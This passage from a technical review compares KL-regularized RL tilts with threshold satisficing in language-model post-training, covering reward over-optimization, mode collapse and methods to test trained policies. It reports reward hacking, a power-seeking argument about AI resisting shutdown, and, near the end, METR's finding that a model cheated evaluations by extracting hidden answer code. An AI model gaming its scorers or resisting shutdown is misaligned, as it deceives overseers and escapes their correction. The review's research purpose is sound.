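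Best-of-N and the tilt are both soft maximizers, so it makes sense that they behave alike. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) describes a worst case for best-of-N, in which the reward model overrates one bad answer. A larger N makes that answer more likely to appear among the candidates and win, so the loss grows at least in proportion to √N times the reward model's error, until it levels off. A threshold satisficer would also accept that answer if it found it, but it would usually have stopped at an earlier acceptable one.

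Over-optimization also occurs when the reward comes from an automatic check. *ARMOR* (2026) describes a late stage of such training in which the reward keeps rising while accuracy on separate test problems collapses. It adds that a policy can still collapse onto a few high-reward patterns even with a KL penalty.

### Replacing the KL penalty

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking as what happens when a policy trained on a proxy gets a lower true reward than the reference policy. In a traffic simulation, for instance, self-driving cars rewarded for average speed blocked the on-ramps so that highway traffic could move freely. The paper assumes that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r over the reference policy's choices. It then uses chi-squared divergence, which penalizes large density ratios more heavily than KL divergence does, to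 set a lower bound on the change in true reward. The bound can be negative, so it doesn't guarantee an improvement.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, work out the exact worst case. Let g be the policy's gain in proxy reward and let χ² be its chi-squared divergence from the reference policy. With both rewards measured in standard deviations, the gain in true reward is at least

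r·g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²).

The first term is the part of the proxy gain that carries over to the true reward. The second is the most that the uncorrelated part of the true reward can subtract. In the running example, the tilt has g = 1.39 and χ² = 3.08, and the threshold satisficer has g = 0.93 and χ² = 1. Their worst cases follow.

| Correlation between proxy and true reward | Tilt (β = 0.5) | Satisficer (τ = 5) |
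|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | +0.99 | +0.77 |
| 0.8 | +0.47 | +0.52 |
| 0.6 | −0.02 | +0.26 |

The tilt has the better guarantee when the proxy is accurate. But at a correlation of 0.6, the tilt could do slightly worse than the reference policy, while the satisficer is still guaranteed to do better than the reference.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in five environments, including a chatbot, a simulated pandemic and a simulated diabetes patient. Some penalties covered only the policy's actions, and others also covered the states those actions led to. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, with each method at its best penalty strength. Higher is better.

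| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL, actions | Chi-squared, actions | KL, states and actions | Chi-squared, states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – | – |
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
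| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

Any penalty was far better than none. For the chatbot, chi-squared's 0.13-point advantage over KL was smaller than the spread between runs with the KL penalty (0.27). When the penalty covered states as well as actions, chi-squared did better than KL in all four other environments, by more than the spread between runs. In the glucose simulation, though, whether the penalty covered states mattered much more than the choice between chi-squared and KL. Slightly smaller insulin doses look harmless one at a time but add up to dangerous glucose levels, another example of multiplication over steps. A chatbot that answers once has no later states to reach, so a penalty on actions alone is the same as one that also covers states.

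Liu and colleagues point out that developers can't use the true reward to choose the penalty strength when they don't know the true reward. They also found that policies trained with the chi-squared penalty still visited states that the reference policy never reached, where the penalty should be infinite. The network that estimated the density ratios was undertrained, and training it longer reduced these visits. Estimation is hard for language models too. *RSPO* (2025) had to clip gradients to keep its chi-squared penalty stable, because the estimate contains the density ratio itself.

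The choice of divergence hardly matters for small departures from the reference policy, because KL divergence is then about half of chi-squared divergence. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) reports a similar pattern for KL divergence and its reverse, which swaps the two policies. In its experiments with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, trained on mathematics problems and kept close to its starting point, both divergences gave nearly the same reward for a given amount of KL divergence.

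None of these comparisons includes a policy that treats all rewards above a threshold as equally good. The chi-squared policy also favours higher rewards above its cut-off, so the experiments compare soft maximizers with one another. The closest evidence on satisficing is still the earlier work on rewards that level off, where capping the reward reduced reward hacking.

### Keeping options open

Some risks may not depend much on whether an agent maximizes softly or satisfices. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) argue that many decision rules, including Boltzmann choice and satisficing, tend to keep an agent's options open. They worry that advanced AI systems with this tendency would resist being switched off and take power from people.

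Their simplest example comes from the video game Pac-Man. If the player goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can reach a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0, which can be assigned in six ways. A maximizer survives in the four assignments where a fruit is worth 10 and dies in the other two. A Boltzmann chooser with β = 1 is likely to survive in the same four and likely to die in the other two. A satisficer that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3 always survives in the two assignments where death is worth 0 and has an even chance in the other four, so it is never more likely to die than to survive.

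The condition for this is retargetability. Let A and B be two sets of outcomes. A decision rule is retargetable from A to B if swapping rewards between outcomes can turn every reward assignment that makes it favour A into n others that make it favour B. Different starting assignments must produce different results. Assignments that make the rule favour B then outnumber those that make it favour A by at least n to 1. In Pac-Man, n is 2 because there are two fruits and one ghost. The result applies to any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the options, including quantilizers with a uniform reference policy and even agents that minimize utility.

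This makes the result broad, but also limits what it shows about satisficing. Averaged over the six assignments, the maximizer, the Boltzmann chooser and the satisficer each survive two-thirds of the time. So does a player who picks an outcome at random, since two of the three outcomes are fruits. The tendency to survive comes from counting outcomes equally, and a reference policy can weight them unequally.

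Suppose the reference policy chooses the ghost 98 percent of the time and each fruit 1 percent of the time. The tilt at β = 1 still favours survival in four of the six cases, because a five-point advantage multiplies the odds by 148. The satisficer favours death in the four cases where death is worth at least 3. So if an AI system's reference policy almost always accepts being switched off, a threshold could preserve that behaviour where a tilt would override it.

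The main objection to the argument is that it counts reward functions, while developers choose the one they train on. Most rearrangements of a reward favour survival, but the chosen reward may not. Turner and Tadepalli accept that their results don't prove anyone will build a power-seeking system, and aren't a concern if the system's goals match human interests. They also note that a trained agent may not pursue its training reward at all.

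But they expect the tendency to grow with ability. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, an early algorithm called DQN never learned to leave the first room, so no reward could steer it towards the others. A better explorer can reach many more outcomes, most of them outside that room, so it leaves the room under most rewards.

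## What trained language models show

Three quantities share the names "temperature" and "β" in work on language models. The sampling temperature T applies while the model writes an answer, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model raises each next-token probability to the power 1/T and rescales. The KL coefficient applies during training and sets the penalty per nat of KL divergence from the reference policy. The implied β is the inverse temperature of the tilt that best matches how often the trained model gives each whole answer. It equals one over the KL coefficient only if training reaches the optimum of J and the model writes at T = 1.

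### Lowering the sampling temperature

Suppose each of the four answers is two words long. The first word is "yes" 55 percent of the time, which leads to A or D, and otherwise "no", which leads to B or C. At T = 0.5 the model squares the probabilities at each step and rescales them, so it starts with "yes" 60 percent of the time. After "yes" it continues to A 99 percent of the time, up from 91, and after "no" it continues to B 80 percent of the time, up from 67. Overall it gives A, B, C and D about 59, 32, 8 and 0.6 percent of the time. The mean reward falls from 3.2 to 2.3 because a low temperature favours outputs that were already likely, regardless of their reward.

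Squaring the probabilities of whole answers would be a tilt, with the model's own log-probability as the reward. Sampling word by word from squared probabilities doesn't produce this tilt, as Karan and Du (2025) show with an example in *Reasoning with Sampling*. The word "a" has one possible continuation, with weight 0.40, and the word "b" has two, with weight 0.25 each. Squaring whole sequences favours "a" by 0.16 to 0.125, but squaring one word at a time favours "b" by 0.25 to 0.16, because it adds up the continuations of "b" before squaring. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains that the two methods differ in general because the model rescales its probabilities at every step, and the product of the scaling factors differs from answer to answer.

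Low temperatures often raise scores because likely answers tend to be correct. In Karan and Du's experiments, lowering the temperature of Qwen2.5-Math-7B raised its score on a set of 500 mathematics problems from 50 to 69 percent without further training. Reinforcement learning reached 79 percent.

The two settings also interact. If a trained model were an exact tilt at β = 0.5, squaring its whole-answer probabilities would double β but also square the reference policy. In the running example, the model would then give D 41 percent of the time, whereas the tilt at β = 1 gives it 69 percent. Researchers therefore have to use a trained model's probabilities at T = 1 to compare it with the formula.

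### Why training may miss the tilt

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows that a policy's shortfall from the best possible J equals the KL coefficient times the KL divergence from that policy to the tilt. In the running example at β = 0.5, the reference policy has a J of 3.2 and the tilt has a J of 5.97, so training starts 1.4 nats from the tilt. For a real model, nobody knows the best possible J, because computing it means averaging over every answer the reference policy could write.

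Early steps don't head straight for the tilt. Give each answer one adjustable score, as in an ordinary softmax, and take a gradient step on expected reward. The step changes each score in proportion to π(a) · (r(a) − mean reward), which is −1.6 for A, 0.54 for B, 0.72 for C and 0.34 for D. D has the highest reward but gains least of the three good answers, because the model rarely produces it. With a learning rate of 0.5, one step gives density ratios of 0.5, 1.5, 1.6 and 1.3 and a mean reward of 4.8. The tilt with the same mean reward has ratios of 0.6, 1.1, 1.7 and 2.2. A run that stopped here would look more like a satisficer than a soft maximizer, although nothing in its objective levels off. (A language model's answers share parameters, so its steps are messier than this.)

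Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that the same effect can be severe. In the case they construct, the base model gives a best answer at least one time in six. Gradient ascent first shifts probability to good but suboptimal answers, so the reward rises steadily while the best answer becomes exponentially rare. Progress then stalls, because an answer with almost no probability contributes almost nothing to the gradient. This happens even with exact gradients and a KL penalty towards the base model. A penalty weak enough to permit a near-optimal policy is too weak to protect the best answer until that answer has already become very rare.

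In practice, training uses sampled answers, which adds another obstacle. If D has probability 0.05, a group of eight samples will not include it 66 percent of the time, and an answer that isn't sampled earns no reward. Training can't reach an answer with zero reference probability even in theory, and sampling puts one with probability 10⁻⁹ out of reach in practice. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) compared 910 training runs across 13 settings. In every setting, the number of successful groups of attempts predicted the outcome better than the number of problems or attempts did.

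Most current algorithms also clip their updates. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026), for example, uses limits of 0.80 and 1.28 on the ratio between a token's new probability and its probability under the policy that generated the current batch. Moving the ratio further beyond these limits does not improve the training objective. This resembles the quantilizer's cap on the density ratio, except that the quantilizer's reference policy is fixed and this one changes with every batch. Increases can therefore compound across batches, and ten successive increases by a factor of 1.28 multiply a token's probability by about 12.

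Some runs also replace the reference policy during training. Huang and colleagues recommend this for their stalled runs, and cite ProRL and DeepSeek's models as examples. Each round then only has to make a local improvement, so it can use a strong penalty. If every round reached its own optimum, each would multiply the weights by exp(β·r), so n rounds at inverse temperature β would tilt the original model as much as one round at n·β. Five rounds with a KL coefficient of 10 would give the same policy as one round with a coefficient of 2, and further rounds would approach pure maximization. The implied β therefore depends on the number of rounds as well as the coefficient.

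### Recipes with and without a KL penalty

Developers who keep the penalty often set its coefficient low. For reasoning models, *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* gives 0.04 as a typical value, which is an inverse temperature (β) of 25. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes 0.001 as common, or β = 1,000. Rewards for reasoning are mostly 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With these rewards and β = 25, the tilt multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 7 × 10¹⁰. If training reached the optimum, the policy would fail only about once in 72,000 attempts on a problem that the base model solves once in a million, which would effectively make it a maximizer.

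Many recipes have no KL penalty. The usual starting point is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which samples a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. According to *BFS-PO* (2026), GRPO's objective includes a KL penalty towards a frozen reference model, and DAPO, a popular successor from 2025, removes it. *UloRL* (2025), a method for training on very long answers, follows DAPO in removing the penalty, and the objective in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* has no KL term either. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) drops the penalty because the policy and a reference model didn't fit together in the memory of two H100 processors. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) says that removing the penalty encourages exploration, but that the model may drift into incoherent or irrelevant answers.

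Other recipes keep the KL penalty. According to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate that reasoning model, REINFORCE++ subtracts a KL penalty from the reward at each token. Dr. GRPO changes how GRPO normalizes rewards and answer lengths, but its objective, as printed in the survey, still includes the KL term. There seems to be no published count of how many recipes drop the penalty. Huang and colleagues find little consensus on which objective to optimize, even among the leading open models.

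Without the KL penalty, the objective is expected reward alone, and the optimal policy maximizes it. Any remaining softness comes from unfinished training, clipping, sampled gradients and the sampling temperature, none of which is a term in the objective that is traded off against reward.

Rewards of 0 and 1 are Simon's two-valued payoff. For a model trained only on correctness, a tilt at a high β is therefore practically the same policy as the threshold satisficer, as it was with capped rewards. The two match because the checker gives an elegant proof and a clumsy one the same reward, so the match doesn't show that the policy would ignore differences in a graded reward. The threshold is also the highest possible reward, as it is for the chess player with a forced mate.

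### Collapse onto few answers

GX-Chen and colleagues ask what a perfectly trained policy would look like, and conclude that under common settings it would concentrate on very few answers. They have two arguments, both from the formula for the odds between two answers under the tilt:

log(π(a)/π(b)) = log(π0(a)/π0(b)) + β·(r(a) − r(b)).

A high β makes even small reward differences decisive. At a KL coefficient of 0.001, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies the odds by more than 10⁴³. When rewards are equal, the second term vanishes and the odds match the reference policy's at every β, so a correct answer that was rare relative to another correct answer remains so. In the running example, C is more probable than D under the tilt only when β is below 0.55, and at β = 10 C has a probability of about six in a billion.

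*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) appears to claim the opposite, that a KL penalty prevents collapse because the optimum gives every answer some probability. The mathematics in both papers is correct. An answer with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ is still possible, but in practice it will never be sampled.

To test the idea, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to output 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. They used several KL coefficients and random seeds. In all but one of the runs with the standard objective, the model ended up giving only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the base model already favoured.

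Their theory doesn't fully explain this result. With equal rewards, the optimum keeps the base model's odds between 1 and 2, so it predicts that the preference for 1 will last but not grow, and it can't explain runs that ended with only 2s. The gradient can explain both outcomes. If two correct answers have probabilities 0.3 and 0.1 and everything else is wrong, one step raises the first answer's score three times as much as the second's, so the odds between them grow. When answers are sampled, chance can start the same process in favour of the rarer one. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the collapse to reward maximization itself, and says that the KL penalty only counteracts this pressure and needs careful tuning.

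As a remedy, GX-Chen and colleagues propose Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), which leaves rewards below a threshold τ unchanged. It replaces each reward above τ with one that offsets the answer's rarity under the reference policy, so that all acceptable answers become equally likely. With τ = 5 and β = 0.5, the four answers would have probabilities of 4, 32, 32 and 32 percent. Reward differences above the threshold thus have no effect under MARA, as with a satisficer, but MARA also removes the reference policy's differences in probability among acceptable answers, which the threshold satisficer keeps.

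In the number task, many MARA runs gave 1 and 2 about equally often. Qwen3-1.7B was also trained on open-ended chat prompts, and its answers were scored with a second reward model not used in training.

| Training method | Second reward model's score | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 1.17 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 |
| RLOO (a similar method) | 1.28 | 3.88 |
| MARA, standard KL penalty | 1.45 | 4.14 |
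| MARA, reversed KL penalty | 1.60 | 4.62 |

The standard errors are about 0.1 for the scores and 0.25 for the kinds of answer, so ordinary training hardly reduced the number of distinct kinds here, and only the last row stands out. The collapse is much milder than in the number task, which suggests that "designed to collapse" describes the optimum better than it describes every trained model.

Another check is pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. With rewards of 0 and 1, the tilt adds β to the log-odds of success on every problem, so it can't lower pass@k. However, *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that, on grade-school mathematics problems, reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32. Both rose when the same procedure started directly from the pretrained model. These were test problems, where the theory doesn't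 guarantee that pass@k won't fall, but the drop is still hard to reconcile with a plain tilt.

*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) fits such cases with a modified formula that also raises the base probabilities to the power 1/τ (this τ is not an aspiration level). Suppose the power is 2, the added log-odds are also 2, and correct and wrong answers are equally spread out. A base success rate of 30 percent then rises to 58 percent, while a rate of 5 percent falls to 2 percent. If the wrong answers cluster on one mistake, the success rate on the harder problem falls further. Karan and Du's measurements support this account, since their GRPO model's answers were heavily concentrated where the base model's likelihood was highest.

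*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) uses 398 prompts to compare the image model Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a version trained by reinforcement learning with a small KL penalty. For prompts that specified a position, such as one object to the left of another, a person found a correct image among eight from the base model 52 percent of the time, while a single image from the trained model was correct 92 percent of the time. For the other prompts, three base images were about as good as one trained image. If all the prompts within each group were equally hard, training multiplied the odds of a correct image by about 120 for the position prompts and by less than 30 for the others, unless the trained model was right more than 99 percent of the time on those. A tilt on correctness would multiply the odds by the same factor for every prompt. These estimates are crude because difficulty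 varies within each group and the trained model had never seen these prompts.

### Plotting the log-ratio against reward

Taking logarithms of the tilt gives, in the form that *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) uses,

log(π(a)/π0(a)) = β·r(a) − log Z.

One can test this directly by sampling many answers to one prompt from the trained model and its reference, scoring them with the reward used in training, and plotting the log-ratio of each answer's probabilities under the two models against its reward. A straight line supports the tilt, and its slope gives the implied β. A plateau above some reward supports satisficing. A spike at the highest reward, with everything else far below, supports near-maximization. Each prompt needs its own plot because Z differs between prompts.

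The running example shows what the plot would look like for several policies, and where it could mislead. The entries are log-ratios in nats.

| Policy | A (reward 0) | B (5) | C (8) | D (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt, β = 0.5 | −3.0 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Tilt, β = 10 | −97 | −47 | −17 | 3.0 |
| Capped tilt, τ = 5, β = 0.5 | −1.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| One gradient step from the reference | −0.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
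| Optimum with a reversed KL penalty, coefficient 2 | −1.6 | −0.9 | −0.1 | 2.6 |
| MARA, τ = 5, β = 0.5 | −2.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.9 |

The spike is a very steep line, so the test distinguishes soft from near-total maximization only by degree. The single gradient step almost produces a plateau, and a researcher would have to follow the model through training to rule that out.

GX-Chen and colleagues note that GRPO may unintentionally apply the reversed penalty because of how it estimates the KL divergence. Under that penalty, the optimal density ratio is proportional to 1/(Λ − r), where Λ is a constant above the highest reward. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that this is equivalent to an ordinary tilt on a reward that curves upwards. The ratio also matches the Softsatisficing formula, applied to density ratios, with an aspiration level that no answer can reach.

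MARA's row rises steadily, even though differences between rewards above 5 don't affect the policy, because MARA favours rare answers and the better answers in this example are also rarer. A careful test would therefore compare answers with similar reference probabilities, or change an answer's reward, retrain, and see whether its log-ratio moves. The test also needs a graded reward, because a correctness check has only two values and any two points lie on a line.

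No published study appears to have made this plot for a trained language model. Theorists mostly assume the exponential form, which *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) calls a "simplifying assumption". Aouad and colleagues compared the tilt with best-of-N, but they computed the tilt by reweighting sampled answers rather than by training a policy. *RiskPO* (2025) plots log-probability against reward, but only for a pretrained model and without the ratio. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) studies how hints shift a model's choice among answers. It derives that a reward for following the hint should raise the hinted answer's log-odds by a fixed amount and leave the relative proportions of the other answers unchanged. However, its measurements compare one model with and without a hint, not a trained model with its reference.

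*Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) provides the closest measurement. It reports average log-ratios for Qwen3-1.7B trained by two methods, each with a fixed reference policy. The average was 6.0 nats for the paper's own method and 19.2 for a rival method, AGRO. These averages over training answers don't show how the log-ratio varies with reward, but they allow a rough check. If the base model solves a problem with probability p, neither the threshold satisficer nor a tilt on correctness can give any answer a density ratio above 1/p, so the log-ratio can't exceed log(1/p). An average of 6.0 nats would require a typical success rate of at most one in 400, which is possible on hard problems. An average of 19.2 would require at most one in 200 million, and a base model that weak would almost never produce a correct answer to learn from. The AGRO model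 must therefore have raised the probability of particular wordings far more than either rule allows. The figures come from one run per method, so they are weak evidence about trained models in general.

*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) hints at which wordings these might be. It compared next-token probabilities before and after reinforcement learning and found the largest differences at the start of the answer, where training had made certain opening phrases much more common. Making an opening more common adds to the log-ratio of every answer that begins with it, whether the answer is right or wrong.

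### Agents that could stop

A language model agent that calls tools over many steps could also satisfice in Simon's original sense, by ending its search when it finds a good enough result. The obvious test is to give an agent a numerical target, leave it the time and means to exceed that target, and record whether it stops on reaching it. No such experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have been published.

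The nearest one concerns stopping when further search is pointless. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) gave agents questions and a source to query, and found that they rarely acted on their own judgments of what came back. Telling them more changed when they stopped but mostly not why:

- With permission to answer without evidence, Qwen3-8B stopped earlier but indiscriminately. When the source would have recovered after three failures, it answered before any real result arrived on 55 percent of questions.
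- With a stated budget of steps, agents tended to stop at the deadline.
- With the stopping rule itself in the prompt, Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B answered early whatever they had judged. No model did as well as when software enforced the rule.

To satisfice, an agent must stop when it judges a result good enough, and in these mostly small models the link between judging and stopping was weak. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) found another sort of rigidity. In a game about filling fishing nets, Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned its initial goal in only 10 of 40 runs. But the players had to fill as many nets as they could, so no number of nets counted as enough.

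Even clear evidence that agents stop once they meet a user's target would not rule out soft maximization. If training rewarded agents for finishing promptly at that point, a soft maximizer of that reward would learn to stop there. It would satisfice with respect to the user's target while still softly maximizing reward over whole transcripts.

Reports of models that exploit their scorers also don't settle whether trained models satisfice or maximize softly. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with its standard agent software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR estimated the length of task the model can complete half the time at about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if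 it counted as success.

Both a determined maximizer and a threshold satisficer could behave this way. Suppose an agent's reference policy solves a task honestly 1 percent of the time and cheats its way to a pass 3 percent of the time. A satisficer that conditions this policy on passing would cheat in three cases out of four, and tilting the policy by a pass-or-fail reward at a high β would give about the same rate. METR also notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect cheating rates, and its scores may not match the reward that OpenAI used in training. To tell the rules apart, a researcher would need the training reward, the reference model, and a task on which cheating scores higher than an honest solution that is already good enough.
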